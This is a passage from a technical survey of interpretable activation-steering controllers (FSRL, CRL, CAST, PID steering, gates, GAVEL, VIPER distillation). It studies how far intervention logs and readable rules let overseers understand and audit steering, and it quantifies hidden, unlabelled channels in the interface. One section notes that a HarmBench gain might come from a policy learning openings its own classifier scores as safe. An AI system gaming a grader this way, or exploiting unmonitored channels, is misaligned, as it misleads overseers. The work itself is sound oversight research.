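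Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it had no useful effect before the model broke down and repeated "school". Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it made the model mention hair in otherwise normal sentences. A label based on where that feature is active might not mention hair.

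Arad and colleagues found that output scores in Gemma 2 were near zero in the first half of the layers, with high scores appearing only in roughly the last third. FSRL steers at layer 12, out of 26 layers in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B. The labels on the features it steers therefore probably describe what those features detect much better than how they affect the output.

In the unsteered 2B model, features classified as style account for 46% of all feature activation on GSM8K and more than half on TruthfulQA and MMLU, compared with 16 to 21% in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues infer that the 2B model's "style" features are mixed up with much of its other computation. If they are right, it is safer to conclude that preference training relied on style from the 9B results than from the 2B results, although the measured ratio is smaller in the 9B model.

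### Interpretability and steering power

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. If they were, a developer could choose the most interpretable dictionary and expect its features to steer well. The study compared 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. Interpretability was scored by how well the features' labels predicted where the features were active. To score steering, a judge rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any of the three is low.

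The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298. Leaving ties aside, this means that for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved a great deal, but the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They compared whole dictionaries, so the result doesn't directly measure whether a clearer label on one feature predicts that feature's effect. It does suggest that developers can't get features that steer well by optimising for readable ones.

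Researchers also disagree about whether SAE features steer well at all. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that uses the same kind of steering score, found that they did worse than much simpler methods. Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had picked the wrong features. The scores below are for Gemma 2 9B. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
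|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering features by output score brings SAE steering close to LoRA. But the filter doesn't account for all of the improvement over AxBench, since the unfiltered features also did better in the new set-up. At layer 31, filtering raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470.

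*Steering LLMs?* reached a similar result by a different method. It matched features to the tags that people had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, rather than asking a language model for labels. It then discarded features with low output scores. Even without this filter, the matched features were surprisingly good at producing the concepts in their labels. Better labelling can therefore strengthen the weak link between an SAE feature's label and its effect. However, the labels in FSRL's logs are of the older, automated kind and came without quality scores.

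Even an accurate label may not cover everything a push does. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary need less strength to change behaviour, because a push along one direction also activates the directions near it. A push logged under one feature can therefore act on a small cluster of them.

### How narrow the interface is

CRL and FSRL can change the language model only by adding multiples of dictionary directions to its residual stream, so the premise that the controller acts only through levers is literally true. The importance of this restriction depends on how much it rules out.

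For FSRL, it rules out little. Ferrao and colleagues show that as long as the set of moved levers stays the same, the steered activation has the form

$$x' = (I + A)\,x + c, \qquad A = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, M\, W_a$$

Here $W_a$ is the adapter's weight matrix, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ holds the dictionary directions, and $M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each lever that moves and a 0 for the rest. The derivation ignores the constraint that feature activations can't go below zero. For the next layer that reads the stream, the intervention is equivalent to a LoRA update of that layer's weights, with rank at most the number of moved levers. Ferrao and colleagues present this as a strength because it makes FSRL expressive enough to stand in for fine-tuning. It is less welcome to an overseer, because the dictionary has 65,536 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so a controller with enough levers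 can produce almost any change to the stream, including changes that have no name.

CRL's interface is much narrower, and one can put a number on it. A choice among 16,384 features carries at most

$$\log_2 16{,}384 = 14 \text{ bits}$$

per token. Over a 400-token answer that comes to 5,600 bits, or 700 bytes, about as much as 700 characters of plain text. A policy that favours a few features uses far less. For FSRL, merely specifying which 95 of 65,536 levers move takes up to about 1,000 bits per token, before counting how far each one moves. The language model doesn't decode these bits like a message. They measure how finely the controller's actions can depend on what it reads in the stream, and that includes information with no label.

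### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied a similar problem in image classifiers since about 2021. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as whether a bird has a hooked beak, and a second network predicts the class from those concepts alone. The model is meant to be transparent by design, because if the class depends only on named concepts, those concepts should explain it.

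In practice, the concept values often carry extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to tell whether a person is male and does so by encoding the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

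$$I(\hat{C}_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept label, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's value for it, $Y$ is the class, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

Leakage usually needs soft concepts, which take values like 0.71 rather than yes or no, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the concept network never learns about the final task. In a test on handwritten digits, a model's value for "is a 4" preserved much of the main variation among the images in general. Leakage also grew as the researchers added more random concepts, and a large enough set of meaningless concepts can carry a great deal of information about the answer.

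*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels contain no information about the classes, so a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should drop to chance accuracy, which is 10% for ten image classes. One design passed, but another leaked strongly because its second stage reads class information from continuous concept values.

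The analogy with steering holds in some ways. FSRL sets continuous strengths on a very large number of features, and its training rewards only the result. CRL chooses a single feature and applies it at a fixed strength, so it is closer to a model with yes-or-no concepts and has less room for hidden information.

Steering should be safer than a concept bottleneck model in one respect. The second stage of a concept bottleneck model learns to use whatever the first stage puts into the concept values, so the two stages can end up passing information that the concept labels don't describe. A steered language model is frozen, so it can't learn to do this, and the controller can exploit only effects that the directions already have. But the speed problem shows that these effects can be enough for a push to work for reasons unrelated to its label.

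Steering is also worse off than a concept bottleneck model, which at least trains on the concept labels. CRL and FSRL never receive any. If someone shuffled all the labels in the dictionary, training would produce exactly the same controller, scores and logged feature numbers, and only the English descriptions would change. A more informative test would replace the dictionary with random directions and retrain. If the controller did just as well, its success would not depend on the features' meanings. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Ferrao and colleagues report such a test.

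The other weakness is that most of the information doesn't pass through the features the controller adjusts. In a strict concept bottleneck model, the whole prediction passes through the concepts, but a steered language model still has its entire residual stream, and the controller only adds to it. A log of the interventions could at best explain the difference between the steered answer and the unsteered one.

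### From known actions to understood behaviour

If every label were accurate and no information leaked, a reader of the log would know what each push meant. They still couldn't work out what the adapter does by adding up the entries, because pushes interact. On the 9B model, removing FSRL's alignment pushes raised the loss by 0.21 and removing its style pushes raised it by 0.75, a total of 0.96. Removing both raised it by 1.64, so about two fifths of the joint effect belongs to neither category alone.

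Accurate log entries can also support a wrong explanation of why steering helps. Most of CRL's 3.31-point gain on MMLU came from answering in the right format. Cho and colleagues found this through a comparison run, separate from the log, in which they restricted the unsteered model to the four valid answers, A to D. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.19%, only 0.36 points below CRL's 55.55%. They describe the features that CRL selects as relating to reasoning, fact retrieval and safety, so someone who saw such features in the log next to the gain might well conclude that steering had helped the model to recall facts.

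The HarmBench gain poses a similar difficulty, because the same classifier trained and graded the policy. The tests also limited each reply to 32 tokens, which is long enough to show an opening apology but not what might follow it. A log of interventions on refusal-related features would look the same whether the model had become safer or had learned to open with phrases that the classifier scores as safe. Cho and colleagues accept that settling the matter would require an independent evaluator.

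Sometimes the feature numbers are more informative than the labels. Ferrao and colleagues list the five features that FSRL amplified most on the 2B model for three prompts, about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s. The same five appeared in the same order each time, led by "legal proceedings and evidence terms". Their proportions also barely changed, with all five strengths for the music prompt about 1.4 times those for the Broadway prompt. At least for the top features, this supposedly context-dependent controller was applying something close to a fixed vector. The labels aren't needed to see this, and nobody could predict from them that the output would be text with the spaces missing.

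Finding such patterns by reading the log is impractical. At 95 feature adjustments per token, a 400-token answer from FSRL produces 38,000 log entries, which would take more than ten hours to read at one second each. Using the log therefore requires a summary, which adds its own errors. Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to group features, and its verdicts on the 2B model's alignment features had a correlation of only 0.45 with a person's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

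## Controllers simple enough to read as they stand

Some controllers have rules simple enough to read directly, so the reader doesn't have to infer them from an intervention log or distil a readable copy. The simplest controller makes one comparison per prompt. The largest, FSRL's adapter, is a matrix with 151 million entries, but a person can still read it one row at a time.

### One comparison per prompt

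Conditional activation steering (CAST) decides once per prompt whether to steer. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use it to make a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It needs a behaviour vector $v$, which pushes the model towards refusing, and a condition vector $c$, which helps to recognise harmful prompts. If $x$ is the prompt's activation at one layer, the controller computes

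$$s(x) = \frac{|c \cdot x|}{\|c\|\,\|x\|}$$

This number lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely $x$ lines up with $c$ or $-c$. Lee and colleagues define it equivalently as the cosine similarity between $x$ and its projection onto $c$, though in practice they also squash the projection slightly. If $s(x)$ falls on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$, the controller adds $\alpha v$ at a fixed set of layers for every token of the reply; otherwise it does nothing.

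An automatic search picks the condition's three settings: the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it. *PatchBench* (2026), which uses CAST as a comparison method, searches thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. A person then sets the strength $\alpha$ and the layers to steer, which makes five settings in total.

For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the only condition for steering is that $s(x)$ at layer 7 is below 0.048. Prompts therefore count as harmful when they are almost at right angles to the vector named "harmful", so a reader who went by the name alone would get even this short rule backwards.

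Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
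| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

A single comparison keeps most of the effect on harmful prompts and removes nearly all the damage to harmless ones. But the test prompts closely resemble those used to produce the condition vector. Both sets of harmful prompts cover the same 45 categories of harm, and both sets of harmless prompts come from the same collection of everyday instructions.

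A controller can also combine conditions. It can refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, with a separate vector and threshold for each. Reversing the threshold comparison negates a condition, so a developer can restrict a health assistant to health questions by refusing everything else. Such restrictions work less well for topics that resemble others. Restricting a model to legal opinions let more unrelated prompts through than restricting it to hate speech, which is easier to distinguish from other topics. Rules that remove refusals for some topics while adding them for others can also interfere with each other.

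### Feedback laws with a few gains

A thermostat measures the gap between the actual temperature and the target, and corrects for it. Engineers often do this with a PID controller, which has three terms: proportional, integral and derivative. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply it to steering, with the model's layers in place of moments in time. The error $r_k$ at layer $k$ is the average activation for texts with the desired behaviour minus the average for texts without it. The steering vector for that layer is

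$$u_k = K_p\, r_k + K_i\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + K_d\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

The three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are the only free numbers in the rule. Suppose the error is a single number that was 4, then 3, and is now 2. With gains of 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the proportional term contributes 2, the integral term adds 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7 because the error has persisted, and the derivative term subtracts 0.05 because the error is shrinking, which gives a total push of 2.65.

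Nguyen and colleagues show that several established steering methods amount to using the proportional term alone. In their tests on prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, the full controller cut the rate of toxic output from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama 3 8B. With only the proportional term, the same method reached 0.68% and 1.21%. These rates differ from the full controller's by about as much as results vary between runs, so most of the benefit comes from the proportional term, the simplest one.

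With so few gains, one can also analyse whether the errors die out or grow. Let $M$ bound how much a layer can magnify an average error, and let $q$ bound how much of the error survives a layer under the proportional term alone. The error then stays bounded under bounded disturbances if

$$q + M K_i < 1$$

For example, if $q = 0.7$ and $M = 1.5$, any integral gain below 0.2 is safe. The analysis approximates each layer as linear and covers only the average error over a dataset, so individual prompts can still have large errors.

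The averages also limit what "feedback" means here. Nguyen and colleagues compute the errors in advance, so once the model is running, every prompt gets the same set of vectors. The feedback rule that Eshraghi and colleagues use to choose which tokens to steer does respond to the text as the model writes it. Their simpler gate steers a token if $u \cdot x \le \tau$, where $u$ points towards the target behaviour. They build $u$ by adding up the directions of the SAE features that best separate target texts from neutral ones, so a reader can list the features behind it. The feedback version turns the same measurement into a probability:

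$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

Here $e_t$ is how far the current token falls short of a target level of alignment, in standard deviations, and $\bar{e}_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls. Probabilities below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. With $p_0 = 0.3$, $\kappa_p = 0.2$ and $\kappa_i = 0.1$, a token that falls short by 1 after an average shortfall of 2 has a 70% chance of a push. The rule has eight numbers: these three, the target level, the length of the controller's memory, the two numbers that standardise the measurement, and the steering strength.

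Eshraghi and colleagues prove that this loop is stable for a range of gains if alignment responds linearly to steering. They say the proof applies to that linear approximation and does not guarantee stability in real text generation. A reader can calculate the probability of a push by hand, but can't predict whether a particular token will get one, because the gate uses a random draw.

### Gates that learn how hard to push

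The gates in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, from October 2026, replace hand-set gains with learned weights. At each layer, the gate for an attribute such as "formal" or "in German" sets the strength of a fixed direction $d$:

$$\alpha = w \cdot x + b, \qquad x' = x + \alpha d$$

The formula is shorter than the feedback law, but $w$ has as many entries as the activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that comes to 131,104 learned numbers per attribute. The formula also allows negative strengths, so a gate for formality could make some tokens less formal.

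These gates work well together only if they are trained jointly. Across nine models and 126 language-behaviour pairs, constant strengths scored 49.6 out of 100, gates trained separately scored 64.8, and gates trained jointly scored 82.5. Asking for both attributes in the prompt scored 72.4. A gate trained alone never receives activations that another gate has already changed. Joint training fixes this, but it also means a person can't fully understand one gate without considering the other.

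A rule can also have far more entries than it has independent parts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, learn a matrix $\Delta$ and steer with $x' = x + \lambda \Delta x$. The matrix should send harmful prompts to a fixed refusal direction $r$ and harmless ones to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B it has 16.8 million entries per layer, which looks hopeless to read. But every harmful prompt has the same target $r$, and it follows from their formula for the best matrix that every column of $\Delta$ is a multiple of $r$. The rule therefore reduces to

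$$x' = x + \lambda\,(a \cdot x)\, r$$

for a single vector $a$. This is a contextual gate without the constant $b$, and all the learned context-dependence is in the 4,096 entries of $a$.

Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the matrix with a two-layer neural network, which is harder to read and performed worse overall. On Llama 3.1 8B, the network stopped 93.4% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, compared with 91.9% for the matrix. However, the model answered only 63.6% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest questions, down from 91.2% with the matrix. The researchers suspect overfitting.

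### Written rules over detected concepts

GAVEL lets a person write the rule in words. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, define "cognitive elements", which are things a model might be doing as it writes, such as making a threat or pretending to be human. A trained classifier takes activations from several layers and estimates, for each token, the probability that each element is present. Rules then combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not". Their rule for catching phishing messages has the form

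$$\text{creating content} \;\wedge\; (\text{click} \,\vee\, \text{grant} \,\vee\, \text{personal information})$$

The last three elements stand for instructions to another person, for example to click on a link. The rule fires if the model is creating content and that content includes at least one such instruction. Someone with no training in machine learning could read this rule, dispute it, or add an exception.

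To train the classifier, Rozenfeld and colleagues collect short texts that express one element, ask the model to revise each text while thinking about that element, and record the model's activations. The classifier also recognizes combinations of elements, though each training example covers only one. In 54% of the harmful conversations it detected, some tokens had several elements at once.

GAVEL is a monitor. Rozenfeld and colleagues name steering as one possible response when a rule fires, alongside stopping the model or replacing its output, but they evaluate only detection. To turn GAVEL into a steering controller, a developer would have to give each rule a direction, a strength and a set of layers. The classifier doesn't supply these, and a direction that works well for detecting a concept may work poorly for steering.

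Each rule would also need a stopping condition. In the experiments, an element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, so the phishing rule would keep steering until the conversation ended. The developer would also need a way to choose between rules that pushed in opposite directions. The classifier was trained on unsteered activations, so the developer would have to check that it still works once steering has changed them.

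### Reading FSRL one row at a time

Unlike these controllers, FSRL sets tens of thousands of levers at once, but each lever still has a simple rule. Lever $i$ moves when

$$|w_i \cdot x + b_i| > \tau_i$$

where $w_i$ is one row of the adapter's matrix and $\tau_i$ is a threshold that the adapter learns for that lever. The 2,304 entries of $w_i$ mean little individually, but the SAE provides a way to translate them. It rewrites the activation as $x = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j + e$, where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction and $e$ is whatever the SAE failed to capture. Substituting this into the rule gives

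$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = \sum_j f_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j) \;+\; (b_i + w_i \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}}) \;+\; w_i \cdot e$$

The dot product $w_i \cdot d_j$ is the amount by which one unit of feature $j$ raises lever $i$, or lowers it if the product is negative. The middle term is the same for every token. The last term is the influence of the unlabelled remainder, which no feature label can explain.

In this invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers and no remainder. The lever is "numbered lists", with $w = (0.3, -0.85)$, a constant term of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1. The feature "recipes" has direction $(1, 0)$, so its dot product with $w$ is 0.3. The feature "small talk" has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, so its dot product is 0.18 − 0.68 = −0.5.

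| "Recipes" | "Small talk" | Value before the threshold | Push on "numbered lists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 | +0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.15 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 + 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.35 | −0.25 |

Two dot products fully describe the policy for this lever, which is to use numbered lists for recipes unless the conversation is chatty. The negative push in the last row has an effect only if "numbered lists" is already active.

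The real adapter for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 levers, and any of 65,536 features could influence each one, so there are about 4.3 billion dot products to read. At one per second, that would take 136 years. Reading only the largest ones could mislead, because about 73 features are active on an average token, and many small effects can outweigh a large one. Seventy features that each contribute 0.01 would together push the lever in the example harder than "recipes" does. Skipping the rarely used levers isn't safe either, because Ferrao and colleagues found that the policy relies on a long tail of them.

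The rows aren't independent, however. All 65,536 levers depend on the same 2,304 numbers in the residual stream, so many must vary in related ways. Grouping them would leave less to read, although the groups wouldn't have labels.

Answering a specific question takes much less work than a full survey. Finding out what makes the adapter suppress a feature related to honesty, for example, means computing and sorting a single row of dot products, which takes a fraction of a second. The same method could help explain why the same five features received the strongest pushes on three unrelated prompts in the logs. The adapter may give these features nearly the same push whatever the prompt, in which case their rows should show a large constant term or a strong dependence on features that are nearly always active. Because the adapter is linear, it is also easy to bound how much the push on a feature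 can vary over a given range of activations.

CRL can't be read this way because its hidden layer makes a feature's effect on a lever's score depend on which other features are active.

A trained component can also take the SAE's feature activations as its input instead of the raw stream. Its weights then take the place of the dot products, and the unlabelled remainder can't affect its output. The smallest version multiplies each feature by its own learned factor, which gives a list that is easy to sort and search, with entries such as "legal terms × 1.3". But this version can't activate a feature that is off or adjust one feature based on another. Letting every feature affect every lever would take 4.3 billion weights, and training would have to set nearly all of them to zero before anyone could read the result. Every version also lacks the information that the SAE misses, which may make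 it a weaker controller.

### Readable rules built from learned parts

These rules look less simple once one also counts the learned parts they depend on.

| Controller | What a person can read in the rule | Learned parts behind it |
|---|---|---|
| CAST on an 8B Llama model | five settings | a condition vector of 4,096 numbers, and a behaviour vector of the same length for each steered layer |
| PID Steering | three gains | one averaged error vector per layer |
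| Feedback gate | eight numbers | one direction built from SAE features |
| Contextual gate on an 8B Llama model | a linear formula | 131,104 weights per attribute, plus one direction per layer |
| GAVEL's phishing rule | four named elements and the words joining them | a classifier for all the elements |
| FSRL on Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 linear rules | 151 million weights and the SAE |

Such a controller may only appear transparent. The rule "If the prompt is harmful, refuse" is easy to understand, but its behaviour depends on which prompts the condition vector flags as harmful, and nobody can tell that by looking at the vector's 4,096 numbers.

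CAST has failed in this way. Sheng and colleagues applied it to three models and tested them on maths problems. Without CAST, Llama 3.1 8B solved 45% of the problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and 81% of those from GSM8K. With CAST, none of the three models solved any problems from either set. Checking only for needless refusals on XSTest would have missed the problem, because Llama still answered 90.0% of those questions, compared with 92.4% without CAST. On the more ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, however, Llama's win rate fell from 50.0% to 31.1%.

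The best reply to the objection is that a person can test each part separately. Sheng and colleagues found the cause on Llama by computing $s(x)$ for the maths problems without looking at the model's answers. Most values fell on the harmful side of the threshold. The rule was working as written but the detector was wrong, so the fix is a better condition vector or threshold. With a controller like CRL, an investigator would have no intermediate value that represents "harmful" and would have to start from the wrong answers.

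Testing each part separately can also reveal a weak one before it causes an obvious failure. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) measured CAST's detectors on toxic text. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic texts a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, were between 70% and 73% on three models. For comparison, a detector that flags everything scores 67% when half the texts are toxic. The study also found that CAST often failed to steer at all, as one would expect with detectors this weak.

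Still, a controller made of reliable parts isn't necessarily reliable. If two detectors each catch 90% of cases and miss cases independently, a rule that requires both will catch only 81%. A part is also testable only if it has a stated task. A person can check whether a prompt is harmful, but a contextual gate outputs a strength, and nobody knows the correct strength for a given token.

Gates trained jointly are especially hard to test separately because each has adapted to the other. One compromise is to train the first gate alone, freeze it, and then train the second with the first active. This scored 78.3, compared with 82.5 for joint training, but adding the second gate does not change the first gate's formula, which the auditor has already checked.

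## Copying a neural policy into a decision tree

Nobody can read a network like CRL's row by row, but researchers can train a decision tree to make the same choices and read the tree instead. Training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one is called distillation.

The decision tree doesn't have to take the same inputs as the neural policy it copies. The policy can take a raw activation vector while the tree tests labelled features of that vector, as long as both inputs come from the same moment.

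The obvious way to copy a neural policy into a decision tree is to run the policy, record each state and the action it chose, and fit a tree to the records. This often works badly in tasks where one choice affects the next.

### How a copy drifts

If a copied steering controller amplifies a different feature from the original at one token, the language model may write a different word. The copy then has to choose which features to adjust for a text that the original would not have produced, and the records of the original's choices contain no examples for that text. This makes another wrong choice more likely, which would move the text even further from what the original would have produced.

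Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed this problem. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the copy chooses wrongly in the states that the original visits, $T$ the number of steps, and $J(\pi)$ the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. A copy $\hat\pi$ trained only on records of the original $\pi^*$ satisfies

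$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

The square arises because the copy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. For example, suppose a copy has a 1% error rate on a 100-step task and never recovers from its first mistake. On average, it will spend about 37 steps in error, compared with one if it recovered immediately after each mistake.

More records of the same kind don't solve this. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by imitating a human driver, on a track that the kart could fall off. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the human's laps were all similar and did not show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained to imitate an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data did not show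 what to do when right beside one.

### Labelling the states that the copy reaches

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows.

1. Run the original, record its states and actions, and train a first copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Look up what the original would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to the data and train a new copy on everything so far.
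5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the copy that does best in validation.

With a steering controller, step 2 would run the language model with the copy's pushes and save the activation vectors. Step 3 would feed those vectors to the neural controller and record which feature it picks, without applying the push. This suits a neural original well because a network can label millions of states, more than a human expert would have time for.

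DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error that any policy of the chosen kind achieves on the states gathered over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the original takes over immediately afterwards. If the original can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the total cost grows in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can make every later step go wrong, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

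After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. With an earlier iterative method, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's copies traveled about 3,000 units through stages roughly 4,250 units long, much farther than copies trained by plain imitation.

DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help predict the next letter. Its own guesses affected only a small part of its input, so there was less drift to correct. How much a steering controller drifts should likewise depend on how strongly its interventions change the text.

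### VIPER's loop

DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which also accounts for how much reward a mistake could lose. They wanted trees because trees are easier to prove things about than networks, but their method has also become a standard way to make readable copies.

VIPER needs two quantities from reinforcement learning. $V(s)$ is the total reward that the original can expect from state $s$ onwards. $Q(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if the first action is $a$ and the original chooses every action after that. The weight of a state is

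$$l(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the cost of taking the worst possible action there. If every action leads to about the same reward, the weight is close to zero.

Like DAgger, VIPER starts each round by running the latest tree, labeling the states it reaches with the original policy's actions, and adding them to the data. It then draws a new training set from all the data, picking each state with probability proportional to $l(s)$, and fits a tree to that set. In the first round, VIPER collects data by running the original policy instead of a tree. After the last round, it returns the best tree from any round.

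VIPER fits the tree with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one question at a time, always choosing the one that best separates the actions. CART needs no changes because the resampling already weights the data.

In this invented example, a steering controller can either change nothing or amplify the feature "expressions of doubt". The tree may contain only one question, about the feature "names of medicines". The data are 100 tokens, each in one of three states, and $Q$ is the chance that the finished answer will be correct.

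| State | "Names of medicines" | Tokens | $Q$, move nothing | $Q$, amplify doubt | Original's choice | $l(s)$ | Tokens × $l(s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | move nothing | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | amplify | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.66 | move nothing | 0.04 | 1.2 |

A single threshold can't separate B from both A and C. Without weights, CART splits A from B and C. C's 30 tokens outnumber B's 10, so the tree moves nothing in either branch. It matches the original policy on 90 of the 100 tokens, but its ten mistakes reduce expected reward by 10 × 0.80 = 8.

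With VIPER's weights, B makes up about 66% of the resampled data. CART chooses the same split, but B now outweighs C, so the tree amplifies doubt whenever the text names a medicine. The tree matches the original policy on only 70 tokens, but its 30 mistakes add up to a loss of 30 × 0.04 = 1.2.

### When the copy that agrees more often does worse

Bastani and colleagues give a more extreme case, a row of states with the start in the middle. The far right end gives slightly less than the maximum reward. The maximum is off to the side near the left end. To reach it, a policy must go left almost all the way and then turn down at exactly the right state, which the original policy does.

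One very simple copy always goes left, and another always goes right. Suppose there are nine states on each side, the maximum reward is 30, and reaching the right end gives a reward of 29.5. Each copy passes through ten states. The left-going copy agrees with the original in nine of them but misses the turn and gets no reward. The right-going copy agrees only in the last state, where there is no other way to go, and gets 29.5.

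The right-going copy scores far better on VIPER's measure. That ranking is correct for someone who wants to replace the original, but the copy would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know what the original does, because it goes in the opposite direction. VIPER's weights favour copies that earn the same reward as the original, even if their fidelity is low.

### Using log-probabilities when there is no Q

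Many policies come without a $Q$ function. CRL's critic, for instance, estimates the value of a state but not of each possible action. For such policies, Bastani and colleagues use

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The idea comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for choosing actions more randomly as well as for doing its task. The optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Its log-probabilities therefore equal the $Q$ values plus a constant that depends only on the state, and this constant cancels in $l(s)$.

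For CRL, the weight takes a simple form. Differences between its log-probabilities are simply differences between its scores $z_i$, so if the original always picks its top feature, then

$$l(s) = \max_i z_i - \min_i z_i$$

An auditor could calculate this directly from the network's output. But the substitution assumes that the policy's confidence reflects how much the choice matters, which ordinary PPO does not guarantee.

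The lowest score is also a poor measure of how much a mistake matters when there are 16,384 features. Suppose the two highest scores are 4.0 and 3.9 and the lowest is −6.0. The weight is the highest score minus the lowest, or 10, so the state counts as critical even though the second feature is almost as good as the first. A copy is much more likely to confuse those two than to pick the worst feature. Features that CRL's mask excludes have a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the calculation would have to leave them out.

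### What the performance bound covers

The theory behind VIPER starts from an exact identity. In each state that the copy visits, take the difference between $V(s)$ and the $Q$ value of the action that the copy chooses. The average of these differences, multiplied by $T$, is exactly the reward that the copy loses relative to the original. Bastani and colleagues use this to prove that, with high probability, one of the copies from $N$ rounds satisfies

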